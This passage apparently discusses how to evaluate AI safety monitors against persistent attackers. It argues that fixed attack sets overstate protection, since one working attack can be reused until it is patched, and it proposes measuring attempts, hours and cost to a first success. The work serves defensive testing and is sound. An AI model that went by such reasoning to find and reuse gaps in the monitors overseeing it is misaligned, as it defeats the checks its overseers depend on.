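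Testing a monitor on a fixed set of attacks measures its average miss rate, but a persistent opponent needs only one attack that works. Suppose a monitor blocks 93 of 100 test attacks. An opponent who finds one of the other seven can keep using it, so the miss rate for that opponent is close to 100% until the company notices and fixes the weakness. How quickly the company fixes it then matters as much as the original miss rate, which is why Stripe's ability to launch a new model within an hour was valuable.

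A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful as the company improves its monitor against it. The score rises partly because the monitor has got better at catching those particular attacks. Keeping some attacks secret from the developers, as Apollo did, reduces this problem but doesn't show how an opponent would respond to the improved monitor.

The most useful measure against a persistent opponent is how many attempts, how many hours and how much money a first success takes. Testers should get the same responses as real users, face the same limits and charges, and start again after each important change to the monitor. Thieves already do much of this testing on payment firms, but an AI company that wants to prevent even one severe failure has to pay for the testing before a real opponent does it.
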